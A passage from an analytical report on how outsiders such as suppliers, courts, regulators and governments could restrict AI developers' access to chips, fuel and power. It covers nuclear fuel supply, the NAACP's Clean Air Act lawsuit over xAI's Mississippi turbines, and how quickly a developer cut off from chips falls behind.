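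The fuel is also already inside the reactor. Operators replace about a third of it at each refueling and then run for 18 to 24 months. If a supplier cut them off at a random point in that period, they would have 9 to 12 months left on average, and longer if the next load had already arrived. A pipeline company can stop an off-grid gas site in hours or days, but a fuel maker would have to refuse deliveries for most of a year, during which the operator could look for another supplier.

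A developer can use this reserve only if the reactor's power can reach its chips, and a conventional reactor can't supply that power without the grid. It needs outside electricity to run its cooling pumps safely, and American safety rules require two separate grid connections. If both fail, the reactor shuts down and diesel generators run the pumps, so even a data center wired directly to the plant would lose power when the grid failed.

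X-energy and Kairos design their reactors to cool themselves without outside electricity, which could make off-grid operation easier. A one-gigawatt site would need 13 X-energy reactors, spares, and large batteries to handle the sudden load changes that training causes. No AI company has announced an order for such a site.

These small reactors also lose part of the fuel advantage. X-energy's reactor burns uranium inside graphite balls about the size of billiard balls, and it takes in about 175 fresh ones a day while running. Because operators add fuel continuously, the core doesn't need to hold many months of spare fuel, so it would lose power sooner than a conventional reactor if deliveries stopped. The owner could make up for this by storing fresh balls. A year's supply for one reactor, about 64,000 balls, would fit in a modest building.

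### The operating license

Every American reactor needs a license from the NRC, which can order a plant to shut down if it finds a safety problem. A first license lasts 40 years, and each renewal can add up to 20. Several of the AI companies' contracts run past the dates when the reactors' licenses expire.

The two licenses at Calvert Cliffs expire in 2034 and 2036, well before a 20-year contract signed in 2026 could end. Constellation has said that Amazon's commitment will help it seek to extend the licenses by another 20 years. Crane's license amendments would allow it to run until April 2034, which would cover only about seven years of Microsoft's 20-year contract. Constellation intends to apply for an extension to 2054. Talen's contract at Susquehanna carries less of this risk because the reactors there are licensed until 2042 and 2044.

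The NRC has usually granted license renewals and would need a nuclear safety reason to refuse one. Still, a developer that moves from gas to nuclear power exchanges local and state permits for a single federal regulator with authority over every plant it might buy from. The government has also committed to lend Constellation $1 billion for the Crane plant.

### Uranium enrichment

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that readily splits, but conventional reactors need 3 to 5 percent. Enrichment plants raise the share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, and few companies run them. In 2022 Russia's state-owned Rosatom had about 44 percent of the world's enrichment capacity, the European company Urenco 29 percent, China's state company 14 percent and France's Orano 12 percent.

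The uranium enrichment market scores about 3,100 on the concentration index that Akimitsu applied to chips, higher than the market for on-site generators. An American buyer that avoids Russia and China can buy large amounts only from Urenco and Orano. The market limited to those two suppliers scores about 5,800, higher than the market for high-bandwidth memory.

Governments have already restricted trade in enriched uranium to put pressure on each other. The United States banned imports from Russia in 2024, with exceptions until the end of 2027. Russia, which supplied about a fifth of the enrichment that American reactors used in 2024, responded that November by restricting exports to the United States. The reactors kept running because operators had fuel in their cores, contracts with other enrichers and, in some cases, continued deliveries under special permission. This is good evidence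 that a sudden refusal to supply does little immediate harm to conventional plants, although neither government was trying to stop deliveries completely.

### The special fuel for new designs

Kairos, X-energy, TerraPower and Oklo designed their reactors for high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, which contains 5 to 20 percent uranium-235. This fuel lets a small core run longer and get more energy from each tonne. Almost nobody outside Russia makes it in commercial quantities. After Russia invaded Ukraine, TerraPower delayed its first plant by at least two years because it had planned to buy Russian fuel.

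The main American source of this fuel is a small Centrus plant in Piketon, Ohio, whose 16 centrifuges can make about 900 kilograms a year. X-energy's reactor produces roughly 165 gigawatt-days of heat per tonne of fuel and turns 40 percent of that heat into electricity, so a gigawatt of capacity would use about 5.5 tonnes a year. The Ohio plant could keep about two of the 80-megawatt units running, or perhaps a third if Centrus diluted its fuel to the slightly lower enrichment that X-energy uses. Amazon's first four units would need 1.8 tonnes a year, and the 5 gigawatts planned for 2039 would need about 28.

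Other reactor builders want the same fuel, HALEU. Antares, which designs very small reactors, signed a multi-year contract with Centrus in September 2026. Until production grows, the Department of Energy allocates much of the supply, some of which comes from old government material. In April 2025 the department promised HALEU to five companies, including Kairos, TerraPower and X-energy's fuel subsidiary.

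The department awarded $900 million each to Centrus and a newcomer, General Matter, in January 2026 to build more HALEU capacity. Centrus expects its first new centrifuges around 2029, shortly before Hermes 2 is due to open. If the centrifuges are late, Google and Amazon could be left with finished reactors and too little fuel to run them, and the federal government would decide whose reactors started first.

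## Permits and lawsuits as a check on private power plants

A company that buys electricity from a utility doesn't need an air permit for the plant that generates it. The utility gets the permit, limits the pollution and answers any lawsuits. A developer that builds its own gas plant takes on these duties, and neighbors can sue if it fails to carry them out.

The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets out what the main federal law, the Clean Air Act, requires of a plant's owner in Mississippi. Nearly every new stationary source of pollution needs a state permit before construction starts. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant also needs a Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) permit. To get one, the owner must model the plant's effect on local air, install the best available pollution controls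 and monitor emissions. An owner who breaks these rules is liable even for an honest mistake.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state agencies handle most enforcement, but private groups can also bring citizen suits against violators, usually after giving 60 days' notice.

### Turbines on trailers in Southaven

xAI's plant in Southaven is about a mile from Colossus 2. On July 25, 2025, the company told Mississippi's environmental agency that it would begin there with temporary turbines. The agency replied four days later, in a letter of two paragraphs, that they needed no permits. It considered them "mobile" because each sat on a trailer, and "temporary" because each would leave within 12 months.

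According to the NAACP's brief, xAI had 18 turbines on the site by the end of August, 27 by December and 33 by mid-April 2026. In July, Stanciuc reported that 59 turbines lacked federal permits, most of them in Southaven, according to emails between regulators and xAI's consultants. xAI had acknowledged 27 in January. By October the total was 69, according to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin, 2026).

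xAI could have applied for permits first. Across the state line, Shelby County had already permitted 15 turbines for Colossus 1, of a model that xAI also uses in Southaven, and required equipment that removes most of their nitrogen oxides, the gases that help form smog. In March 2026 Mississippi issued a PSD permit for the permanent Southaven plant, which xAI expects to finish early in 2027, DeSoto County News reports. The NAACP's figures show how much difference a permit makes. The first 27 turbines, with a capacity of 495 megawatts, could emit about 1,730 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The permanent plant would have more than twice the capacity and emit about 425 tons, or roughly a tenth as much per megawatt.

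In April the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) appealed the permanent plant's permit, arguing that the 41 turbines would be among the area's largest sources of smog-forming pollution. Residents have brought a separate class action over noise, and xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to throw out several of its claims, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

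The permanent turbines are late, so on July 30 Mississippi let xAI run 13 of the temporary ones past the 12-month limit. Three of them may stay up to five months longer, News From The States reports. The extension weakens the state agency's reasoning, because the exemption required the turbines to be both mobile and temporary.

### Why a trailer may not make a turbine mobile

The NAACP, a civil rights organization with members who live near the plant, gave notice in February 2026 and sued xAI and its affiliate MZX Tech on April 14. The case depends largely on what counts as a mobile source.

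Mississippi's air rules exempt mobile sources but don't define them. The NAACP therefore relies on the EPA's definition, which covers motor vehicles, nonroad vehicles and nonroad engines. The turbines don't move under their own power or carry anything, so they aren't vehicles. That leaves nonroad engines, which include portable generators on building sites. But the EPA excludes any engine covered by its performance standards for stationary sources, which apply to gas turbines that burn more than 10 million Btu of fuel an hour. A turbine burning that much fuel generates only about one megawatt of electricity, and the first 27 turbines in Southaven averaged 18 megawatts each.

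In the NAACP's view, the trailers don't change this. One common model in Southaven is almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds, and xAI placed its turbines on concrete pads and connected them to gas, water and power lines. In January 2026 the EPA wrote that a turbine on a trailer can still be stationary. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* notes the tension between that statement and the government's later support for xAI, although the statement came in a rule about performance standards, not construction permits.

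The NAACP argues that the Act contains no exemption for temporary plants. Mississippi's rules provide for permits that cover a plant as it moves from site to site, which would make little sense if short stays needed no permit.

### The Justice Department's attempt to end the case

On June 15 the federal government asked to join the suit and have it dismissed. In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice argued that a private group could not pursue penalties the government had chosen to forgo, because any civil penalties would go to the US Treasury and the Constitution gives the executive branch the power to execute the law. In July the department added the EPA's administrator to the motion, correcting what Kanu and Wittenberg (2026), in *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*, describe as an apparent mistake.

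The department also argued that the suit threatened national security. In an attached declaration, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". He wrote that Grok had enabled US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, part of the war with Iran.

Stanley's evidence that the military needs these particular turbines is weaker. He warned that limits on energy or spare computing power could keep the Pentagon from deploying and upgrading Grok in the future, which is a more limited claim than saying current operations would fail. He also counted Grok as one of four leading models that can support national security work, and one of three suited to critical operations on classified networks. The Pentagon therefore has alternatives, though Stanley said Grok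 has features the others lack.

The government argued that courts could not review its decision to drop an enforcement case, whatever its reasons. Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the case but not end it, and she called the security argument irrelevant to the motion. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) quotes her finding that no "fairly possible" reading of the Act gives the government that power. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, represents the NAACP, but it quotes the order directly. A federal appeals court had already refused to pause the case.

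Brown noted that Congress had given regulators one way to block a citizen suit, by bringing their own case and pursuing it diligently. Neither the EPA nor Mississippi had done so. Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that on October 23 the Justice Department instead filed a claim against the NAACP within the same case. The department asked Brown to declare that the suit could not continue over the government's objection.

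A week later, on October 30, Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan, that the NAACP can sue and that citizen suits of this kind are constitutional. xAI had argued that it relied on the state's letter. Brown accepted that Mississippi had told the company its view but held that the state's view did not bind the court, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

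Brown's refusal to dismiss the case allows the plaintiffs to try to prove it, but she has not yet decided whether xAI violated the Clean Air Act. She has rejected the company's main legal defense, however, so xAI will probably have to win on other grounds or on appeal.

### What the court could order

The NAACP wants Brown to declare that xAI broke the law, stop the turbines until they have permits, require the best available pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Over a year, the maximum penalty would be $45 million if the court counted a single violation, or $1.2 billion if it counted each of the first 27 turbines separately. By Thomas' estimate, half a gigawatt of computers brings in $5 billion to $6 billion in revenue a year, so even the larger penalty might not have persuaded xAI to wait for permits.

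An order to shut down the turbines would hurt more and could also affect Anthropic, which rents part of Colossus 2. In May, the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines before a full trial. To grant one, Brown would have to find that the NAACP is likely to win and likely to suffer harm that money can't repair. She would also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. Grok's military role could matter here, even though it was irrelevant to the government's motion to dismiss.

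Brown had not ruled on the injunction by late October, and Earthjustice's case page, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, lists no decision after October 30. Since then, xAI has connected Colossus 2 to the TVA grid. If the connection supplies nearly as much power as Musk claims, an injunction would do xAI less damage, which weakens its case against one. The permanent plant may also open before a trial ends. The company could then remove the temporary turbines, making a shutdown order pointless, but it could still owe penalties. Under Mississippi's rules, a later permit doesn't excuse an owner who built or operated without one.

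### Protection for a developer the government needs

Federal and state officials have taken xAI's side at almost every stage. Mississippi exempted the turbines, declined to enforce the permit rules and extended the deadline for some turbines. Governor Tate Reeves wrote in support of the company, citing its $20 billion investment in Mississippi and warning that a shutdown would disrupt the state's economy. The Justice Department intervened against the plaintiffs, and the Pentagon vouched for the product.

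A developer that the government relies on may therefore gain protection from local and private challengers. The administration had other reasons to intervene, including its general support for AI and energy projects, and Earthjustice's lawyers accuse it of shielding a wealthy company. It is hard to tell how much the military's use of Grok influenced the decision to intervene, but few owners of unpermitted gas turbines could have obtained a declaration from the Pentagon.

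So far this protection has come from officials, not the courts. It is valuable because it leaves enforcement to private groups that must pay for years of litigation, but it could disappear with a change of administration or a quarrel with the current one. The EPA could bring its own case against the same turbines, and Brown's reading of "mobile sources" would help the agency.

Companies without such allies have more reason to be careful. In August, Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to treat a state agency's approval as important but not conclusive, and both October rulings support that advice.

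### The Jupiter pipeline and the Vineland permit

Opponents of Project Jupiter, the Stargate site in New Mexico, have affected its schedule more than the NAACP has affected the schedule in Southaven. The lack of an approved pipeline route has delayed the first gas by at least six months. At Thomas' rate, a six-month delay costs $5 billion to $6 billion in revenue for each gigawatt of computers that would otherwise be running. The loss is probably smaller, because Bloom could not have delivered all of Jupiter's fuel cells by August anyway. Local opposition had also pushed the project to switch from turbines to fuel cells, but the permit dispute continued after the change.

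In Vineland, New Jersey, a delayed air permit is holding up a data center's on-site gas plant. The cloud company Nebius plans to use the site to supply computing power to Microsoft. Microsoft is less exposed to the delay than an owner would be, because it can rent capacity elsewhere while the builders wait.

The timing of the dispute explains much of the difference from Southaven. A developer that needs a permit or a pipeline route before it can start loses money every month officials take to decide. xAI's turbines were already running when the NAACP sued, so the NAACP has to persuade a judge to order them shut off, and xAI keeps using their power in the meantime.

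### Faster approval in Ohio, disconnection in Texas

Several states have made it easier to build private plants. Ohio's House Bill 15, passed in 2025, set deadlines for the state board that approves power plants and made it simpler for large customers to generate their own electricity. West Virginia went further the same year with House Bill 2014, which keeps counties and cities from applying their zoning and noise rules to certain data centers and the power plants that serve them. Residents elsewhere still use such rules to delay projects.

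These laws can shorten a state's own procedures, but they can't waive the Clean Air Act. Although Mississippi granted the Southaven exemption in only four days, the exemption left xAI open to a federal lawsuit that a proper permit would have made much harder to bring.

Texas has encouraged private power but has also tightened control over large users of its grid. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, lets ERCOT disconnect new large users or order them to switch to backup generators. These are strong physical controls, but they apply only in emergencies, so Texas couldn't use them to punish a developer or stop a training run it considered dangerous. The law exempts off-grid sites, which gives developers another reason to build their own plants.

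### Delays, but no cancellations

None of these disputes has yet stopped a project.

| Project | Check | Effect by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Southaven (xAI) | Clean Air Act suit | No known delay; legal costs and possible penalties |
| Jupiter (OpenAI) | Pipeline approval and permit proceedings | Gas at least six months late; fuel cells instead of turbines |
| Vineland (Microsoft, through Nebius) | Air permit | Delay |
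| Susquehanna (Amazon) | FERC's rejection of a direct connection | About seven months' delay; power now comes over the grid |

Southaven offers the least evidence that a lawsuit restrains a developer. xAI had 33 turbines there when the NAACP sued, and six months later it had 69. An injunction could still restrain xAI, but the company has already had power from turbines without permits for more than a year.

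Even if the plaintiffs won completely, they would have little influence over AI itself. Air pollution law lets them demand cleaner turbines, but a developer that installs the pollution controls and obtains its permits can still train whatever models it likes.

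## How long a developer could run and compete after a cutoff

The chips powered by xAI's temporary turbines in Southaven would stop the same day if a judge ordered xAI to shut the turbines down, unless the grid could carry the load. But if Nvidia stopped selling GPUs to xAI, every chip already at Colossus would keep working, and xAI would fall behind only as its rivals added more.

The table compares seven cutoffs. Each row assumes that suppliers refuse one developer and keep serving everyone else.

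| What the developer loses | When the loss begins to hurt | What stops | How long a replacement takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's GPUs | About 5 weeks (est.) | Growth | 2.5 years for the first chips of a new in-house design, 3.5 for large numbers (est.) |
| Its chip design partner | About 5 weeks (est.) | Growth | 1 to 2 years (est.) |
| TSMC's wafers and packaging | About 3 months (est.) | Growth | About 2 years, and then fewer chips (est.) |
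| High-bandwidth memory | About 3 months (est.) | Growth | Over a year, until the shortage eases (est.) |
| Service for on-site engines | About 2.5 years (est.) | Existing chips, gradually | 8 to 19 months for new engines |
| Gas at an off-grid site | Hours to days (est.) | Existing chips | 19 months for one 13-mile pipeline |
| The grid, at a site without generators | At once, or after some hours on batteries | Existing chips | 8 to 19 months for engines to arrive, or up to 7 years for a new connection |

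The entries marked "est." combine lead times and stock levels from comparable companies. The others come from a single order, project or district, so another developer's wait might be much longer or shorter. A company that lost Nvidia as a supplier could also buy chips from AMD, which would be faster than designing its own if AMD had any to spare.

The five-week figure comes from CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025 CoreWeave was buying GPUs only about five weeks before switching them on, down from about three months at the start of that year. Larger stocks are expensive. CoreWeave added 260 megawatts in the last quarter of 2025, enough for roughly 120,000 GPUs. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, stockpiling a quarter's supply would tie up $3.6 billion to $4.8 billion. A cutoff by TSMC or the memory makers would take longer to have an effect because their parts go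 into a chip about eight weeks before its sale, so chips already in production would keep arriving for a while.

Google may have a larger reserve of unused chips. Epoch AI estimates that it had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, but that only 3.4 million were in operation. The two estimates use different methods, but part of the difference could be chips that don't yet have a building or power.

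A cushion of that size wouldn't last long at the rate Google now adds chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s. If Broadcom stopped shipping, its TPU customers, mainly Google, would miss out on new computing power equal to two fifths of what Google owned at the end of 2025 within three months.

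### Losing power and losing chips

Suppose a developer's fleet would normally grow 2.5 times in a year, close to the recent worldwide rate. In the first month after a chip cutoff, it would do about 4 percent less computing than planned. Over a full year, the shortfall would reach about 39 percent. A blackout at all its sites would stop all its computing immediately. If the blackout lasted for about the first six months of the year, the developer would lose as much computing as it would by going the whole year without new chips.

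Few outsiders could cut off power to a whole company, though. Google's data centers draw on many utilities in many states and countries, so a utility or pipeline company could stop only some of them. xAI is much more exposed because Colossus 1 and 2 are both in the Memphis area. At the end of 2025, they held the equivalent of about 550,000 H100s, nearly all the computing power xAI owned.

### A developer's share of the world's computing power

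A developer that receives no new chips falls behind for two reasons: its own chips wear out, and other companies keep buying. Its share of the world's AI computing power after *t* years is

share = *s*(1 − *f*)^*t* / [*s*(1 − *f*)^*t* + (1 − *s*)*g*^*t*]

where *s* is its share at the start, *f* is the fraction of its chips that fail each year and *g* is the factor by which everyone else's computing power multiplies each year. The numerator is the developer's remaining computing power, and the denominator is the world's.

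If TSMC refused to make chips for a company of Google's size, with a quarter of the world's computing power, the company's share would fall to about 9 percent after one year and about 3 percent after two. This assumes that 9 percent of its existing chips fail each year and that everyone else's computing power triples annually. If the world's total starts at 1 unit, after one year the company has 0.25 × 0.91 = 0.2275 units and the others have 0.75 × 3 = 2.25, so its share is 0.2275 ÷ 2.4775, or about 9 percent.

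#### How many chips fail

The 9 percent is based on failures that Meta recorded while training Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, and attributes 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, the yearly rate would be 220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54, or 9 percent.

The rate of permanent loss was probably lower, because technicians can often reset or repair a GPU that has interrupted a training run. Hardware also tends to fail more often in its first months, when defective units break. The figure is therefore best treated as a dated upper bound, though it might be too low for an old fleet whose owner can't get spare parts. Newer systems put dozens of GPUs in one rack with shared cooling and power, so one broken part can idle many working chips.

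Even if a fleet lost 9 percent of its remaining chips each year, it would take more than seven years to shrink by half. A developer with secure power could therefore keep serving users long after its hardware had become uncompetitive.

#### How fast everyone else grows

The best current value for *g* is about 2.5. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, the total soon grows at nearly the same rate, because most of it is recent. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives a similar figure of 2.6 for computing capacity. Epoch AI's older estimate, a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, includes the surge of 2023.

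A cutoff would itself raise *g*, because suppliers could sell the missing chips to the developer's rivals. If the world's total still grew to 2.5 times its size while a company with a quarter of it added nothing, the others' holdings would triple, from 0.75 to 2.25 times the original total. The example's value of 3 therefore fits the first year of a selective cutoff better than 2.5.

| Assumptions, starting from a 25 percent share | After 1 year | After 2 years |
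|---|---|---|
| 9 percent fail; others grow 3 times a year | 9 percent | 3 percent |
| 9 percent fail; others grow 2.5 times a year | 11 percent | 4 percent |
| None fail; others grow 2.5 times a year | 12 percent | 5 percent |
| 9 percent fail; others grow 4.6 times a year | 6 percent | 1 percent |

The uncertainty about failures hardly matters over two years, since even a fleet of chips that never failed would fall to 5 percent. The last row uses Li's estimate of how fast the capacity to run AI agents has grown. That capacity has grown faster than raw computing power, and a developer with old chips would miss any part of the gain that comes from better hardware, so it would fall behind faster in serving agents than a comparison in H100-equivalents suggests.

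A developer's share of the world's computing power is also a poor measure of how it compares with its closest rival. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in each of 2024 and 2025. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had about 90% as much as OpenAI. If DeepMind had then received no more chips while OpenAI quadrupled again, DeepMind would have had less than 25% as much a year later. Adding the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that served Google's cloud customers would have raised that to nearly 40%.

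### A halt that affects everyone

An earthquake or a blockade that stopped TSMC would instead cause Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD to run out of new chips at roughly the same time. Nvidia's inventory at the end of 2025 was worth $21 billion, about 30 percent of a quarter's sales, so it would last about four weeks at the usual rate of sales. After that, nearly everyone's fleet would shrink by the same fraction *f* each year. With *g* = 1 − *f* in the formula, the two shrinkage factors cancel, so the share stays at *s* however long the halt lasts.

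A halt at TSMC would therefore slow the whole industry without changing the order of the leading companies much. Cutting off a single developer can ruin its position within two years, but if its rivals buy the chips, the world trains and runs just as much AI as before. A selective cutoff would thus suit a government worried about one reckless company, but would achieve very little for one worried about the pace of AI in general.

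Shares would still shift somewhat in a general halt. The formula applies to companies that own their chips, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. With no new hardware coming, a cloud company could raise its prices when a contract ended, and one with its own models, such as Google, could keep the chips for them. Long contracts would protect a renter for a few years at most.

Companies with chips from other factories would also gain. Samsung could keep making Tesla's AI6 in Texas. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the Chinese company Huawei had become their main source of new computing power. If China's total doubled every year while everyone else's shrank by 9 percent a year, its share would reach 10 percent after one year and 20 percent after two. Annual doubling is probably too generous an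 assumption. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain.

### Better models from the same chips

As algorithms improve, a frozen fleet can still produce better models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how much this is worth. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to put every model on a single scale of ability, then fitted the equation

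*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's ability, *F* is the number of operations used in training and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they compared models from the same family, such as Meta's Llama 2 models, which share a training method but differ in size. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

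Based on the same numbers, a developer's models would gain about 0.3 points a year with a fixed amount of training compute. The best models in the world gained 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. After a year without new chips, the developer would be a quarter of a point, or five and a half months, behind the leaders. After two years it would be eleven months behind. Losing 9 percent of its chips would set it back only about ten days.

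These estimates are rough. The value of *k* differed considerably across the three Llama families, and Ho and colleagues estimate that compute needs fall by a factor of 1 to 50 each year. The corresponding gain at fixed compute is 0.1 to 0.5 points a year, so a developer might be one to ten months behind after the first year.

The developer could also move chips from serving users to research and training. OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between the two in 2025. Using all of it for research and training could have doubled the size of its largest training run, which by the same equation is worth about two and a half months of progress at the frontier. A developer could do this only once, and would give up most of its income.

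Anthropic's recent models suggest that training runs don't need an enormous fleet of chips. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 100,000 H100s would complete 10^26 operations in about two weeks. Anthropic had the equivalent of nearly 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025.

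A developer cut off from new chips could therefore still train a model as large as today's best many times over. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a restraint that doesn't depend on counting chips: companies would each stop at agreed levels of pretraining loss until they could monitor their models' behavior well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The limit would apply whether or not a developer could still add chips. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warns that it misses what models learn in the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches them to solve problems and write code.

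### Whether better algorithms need more chips

The estimate of 0.3 points a year comes from a period when the leading companies' computing power was growing very quickly. They used much of it for experiments, and Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer that couldn't add chips might find fewer new methods and so fall behind faster than the estimate implies.

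Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this dependence, which the researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose a cut-off developer and its rival begin with equal resources, and the rival's research compute then grows 2.5-fold each year while the developer's stays constant. After one year the developer progresses (1 ÷ 2.5)^0.45 = 66 percent as fast as its rival, and after two years 44 percent as fast. If the rival maintains the pace that Ho and colleagues measured, the developer falls further behind as its own progress slows.

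| Assumption about the cut-off developer's algorithms | Months behind after 1 year | Months behind after 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| They improve at the usual rate | 5.5 | 11 |
| They improve more slowly, for lack of research compute | 7 | 15 |
| They don't improve at all | 12 | 24 |

The objection is sound, but it changes the answer less than one might expect. Even in the middle row, the developer's models keep improving, and after two years they are better than the leaders' models were at the start of the cutoff. The developer could also copy methods that its rivals publish, though the most valuable ones may stay secret. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had found most informative from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this to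 withhold information that could speed up other developers.

In principle, more labor can make up for missing compute. In Tadepalli's model, the developer would need 2.1 times its rival's research labor after one year and 4.5 times after two. No company could hire that many good researchers, but AI systems now do part of the work. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models.

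Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent figure. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute to test their ideas, so some of the credit belongs to the extra chips. Counting that credit separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR and Tadepalli could both be right, since more experiments could explain the acceleration even if bigger training runs don't. A developer under a cutoff already has enough chips for a large training run, so what matters is how much compute it has for experiments.

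Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how much AI labor would be needed to replace those extra experiments. If labor and compute matter equally, labor has to grow by the square of the desired speedup, so tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes nine times the labor. Cotra estimates that doubling Anthropic's overall pace has taken roughly a tenfold increase in research labor, and that the increase must keep growing because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Because AI researchers also run on chips, a developer with a fixed fleet would have to choose between running more AI researchers and running the experiments they propose.

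Some algorithms may also be of little use to a developer that can't grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical method that saves a tenth of the compute in a small training run but makes a very large run four times as efficient. A cut-off developer would get only the benefit available at its own scale. Davidson guesses that this slows progress on fixed hardware only slightly, because companies probably measure their algorithmic gains every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test how much gains depend on scale.

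Withholding chips would give outsiders the least leverage if AI-driven research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also by Tadepalli, simulates this case with no growth in compute or human labor. The acceleration sustains itself only if AI systems learn to do a larger share of research tasks and come to need less compute to run, both quickly enough. This happens in 49 percent of the simulations. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves. If the acceleration did sustain itself, the developer could continue its most dangerous work in its existing data centers without buying more chips, and outsiders would have to cut off the power to stop that work.

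## Who could withhold the remaining inputs, and whether they would

As far as is publicly known, nobody has cut off a leading American AI developer's chips or electricity to change how it builds AI. Governments have the broadest power to do so, because they can order even an unwilling supplier to stop selling. But legislators wrote most of those powers with foreign buyers in mind, and suppliers acting alone have good reasons to keep serving large customers.

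### How American export rules reach foreign factories

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which American goods and technologies need an export license. It also has authority over many goods that never enter the United States. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* explains that items made abroad with American technology may fall under its regulations.

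The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) describes two conditions that must both hold. The first is that the item comes directly from listed American technology or software, or from a plant that is, or has a major component that is, a product of such technology. The second concerns the destination, the buyer or the intended use.

Advanced chips nearly always meet the production condition. TSMC etches, coats and inspects wafers with American machines, and one essential machine can bring every chip on a line under the rules. Whether a chip needs a license then depends on the buyer. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries to its Entity List of restricted companies. Foundries then needed an American license to send them chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on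 advanced chips*. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the approach to chipmaking equipment.

An American developer doesn't meet the buyer condition. The rules also don't cover a shipment from Taiwan to Texas, because it is an import and they apply to exports from the United States and shipments between foreign countries. HBM often travels from South Korea to Taiwan for packaging, so BIS could try to get around this by requiring a license for stacks meant for one American company's chips. It has never publicly tried this, and a court would probably ask why a law about foreign threats applied to a data center in Tennessee.

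### What the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea control

| Government | What it could withhold | Could it single out one American developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's EUV machines | Only one that builds its own chip factory |
| Taiwan | TSMC's wafers and packaging | Yes, if the developer has its own chip design |
| South Korea | HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung | Yes, if the memory maker knows which chips the stacks are for |

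The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. It has no similar leverage over Google or OpenAI, which don't buy these machines, but it would gain that leverage over SpaceX if Terafab went ahead.

Taiwan has the most direct control. In 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, on its export control list, and it could legally restrict other buyers too. But Taiwan relies on American weapons and political support against China, and customers based in North America provided about three quarters of TSMC's revenue in 2025. Cutting off Google would endanger both that support and that revenue. South Korea, which hosts American troops, is in a similar position.

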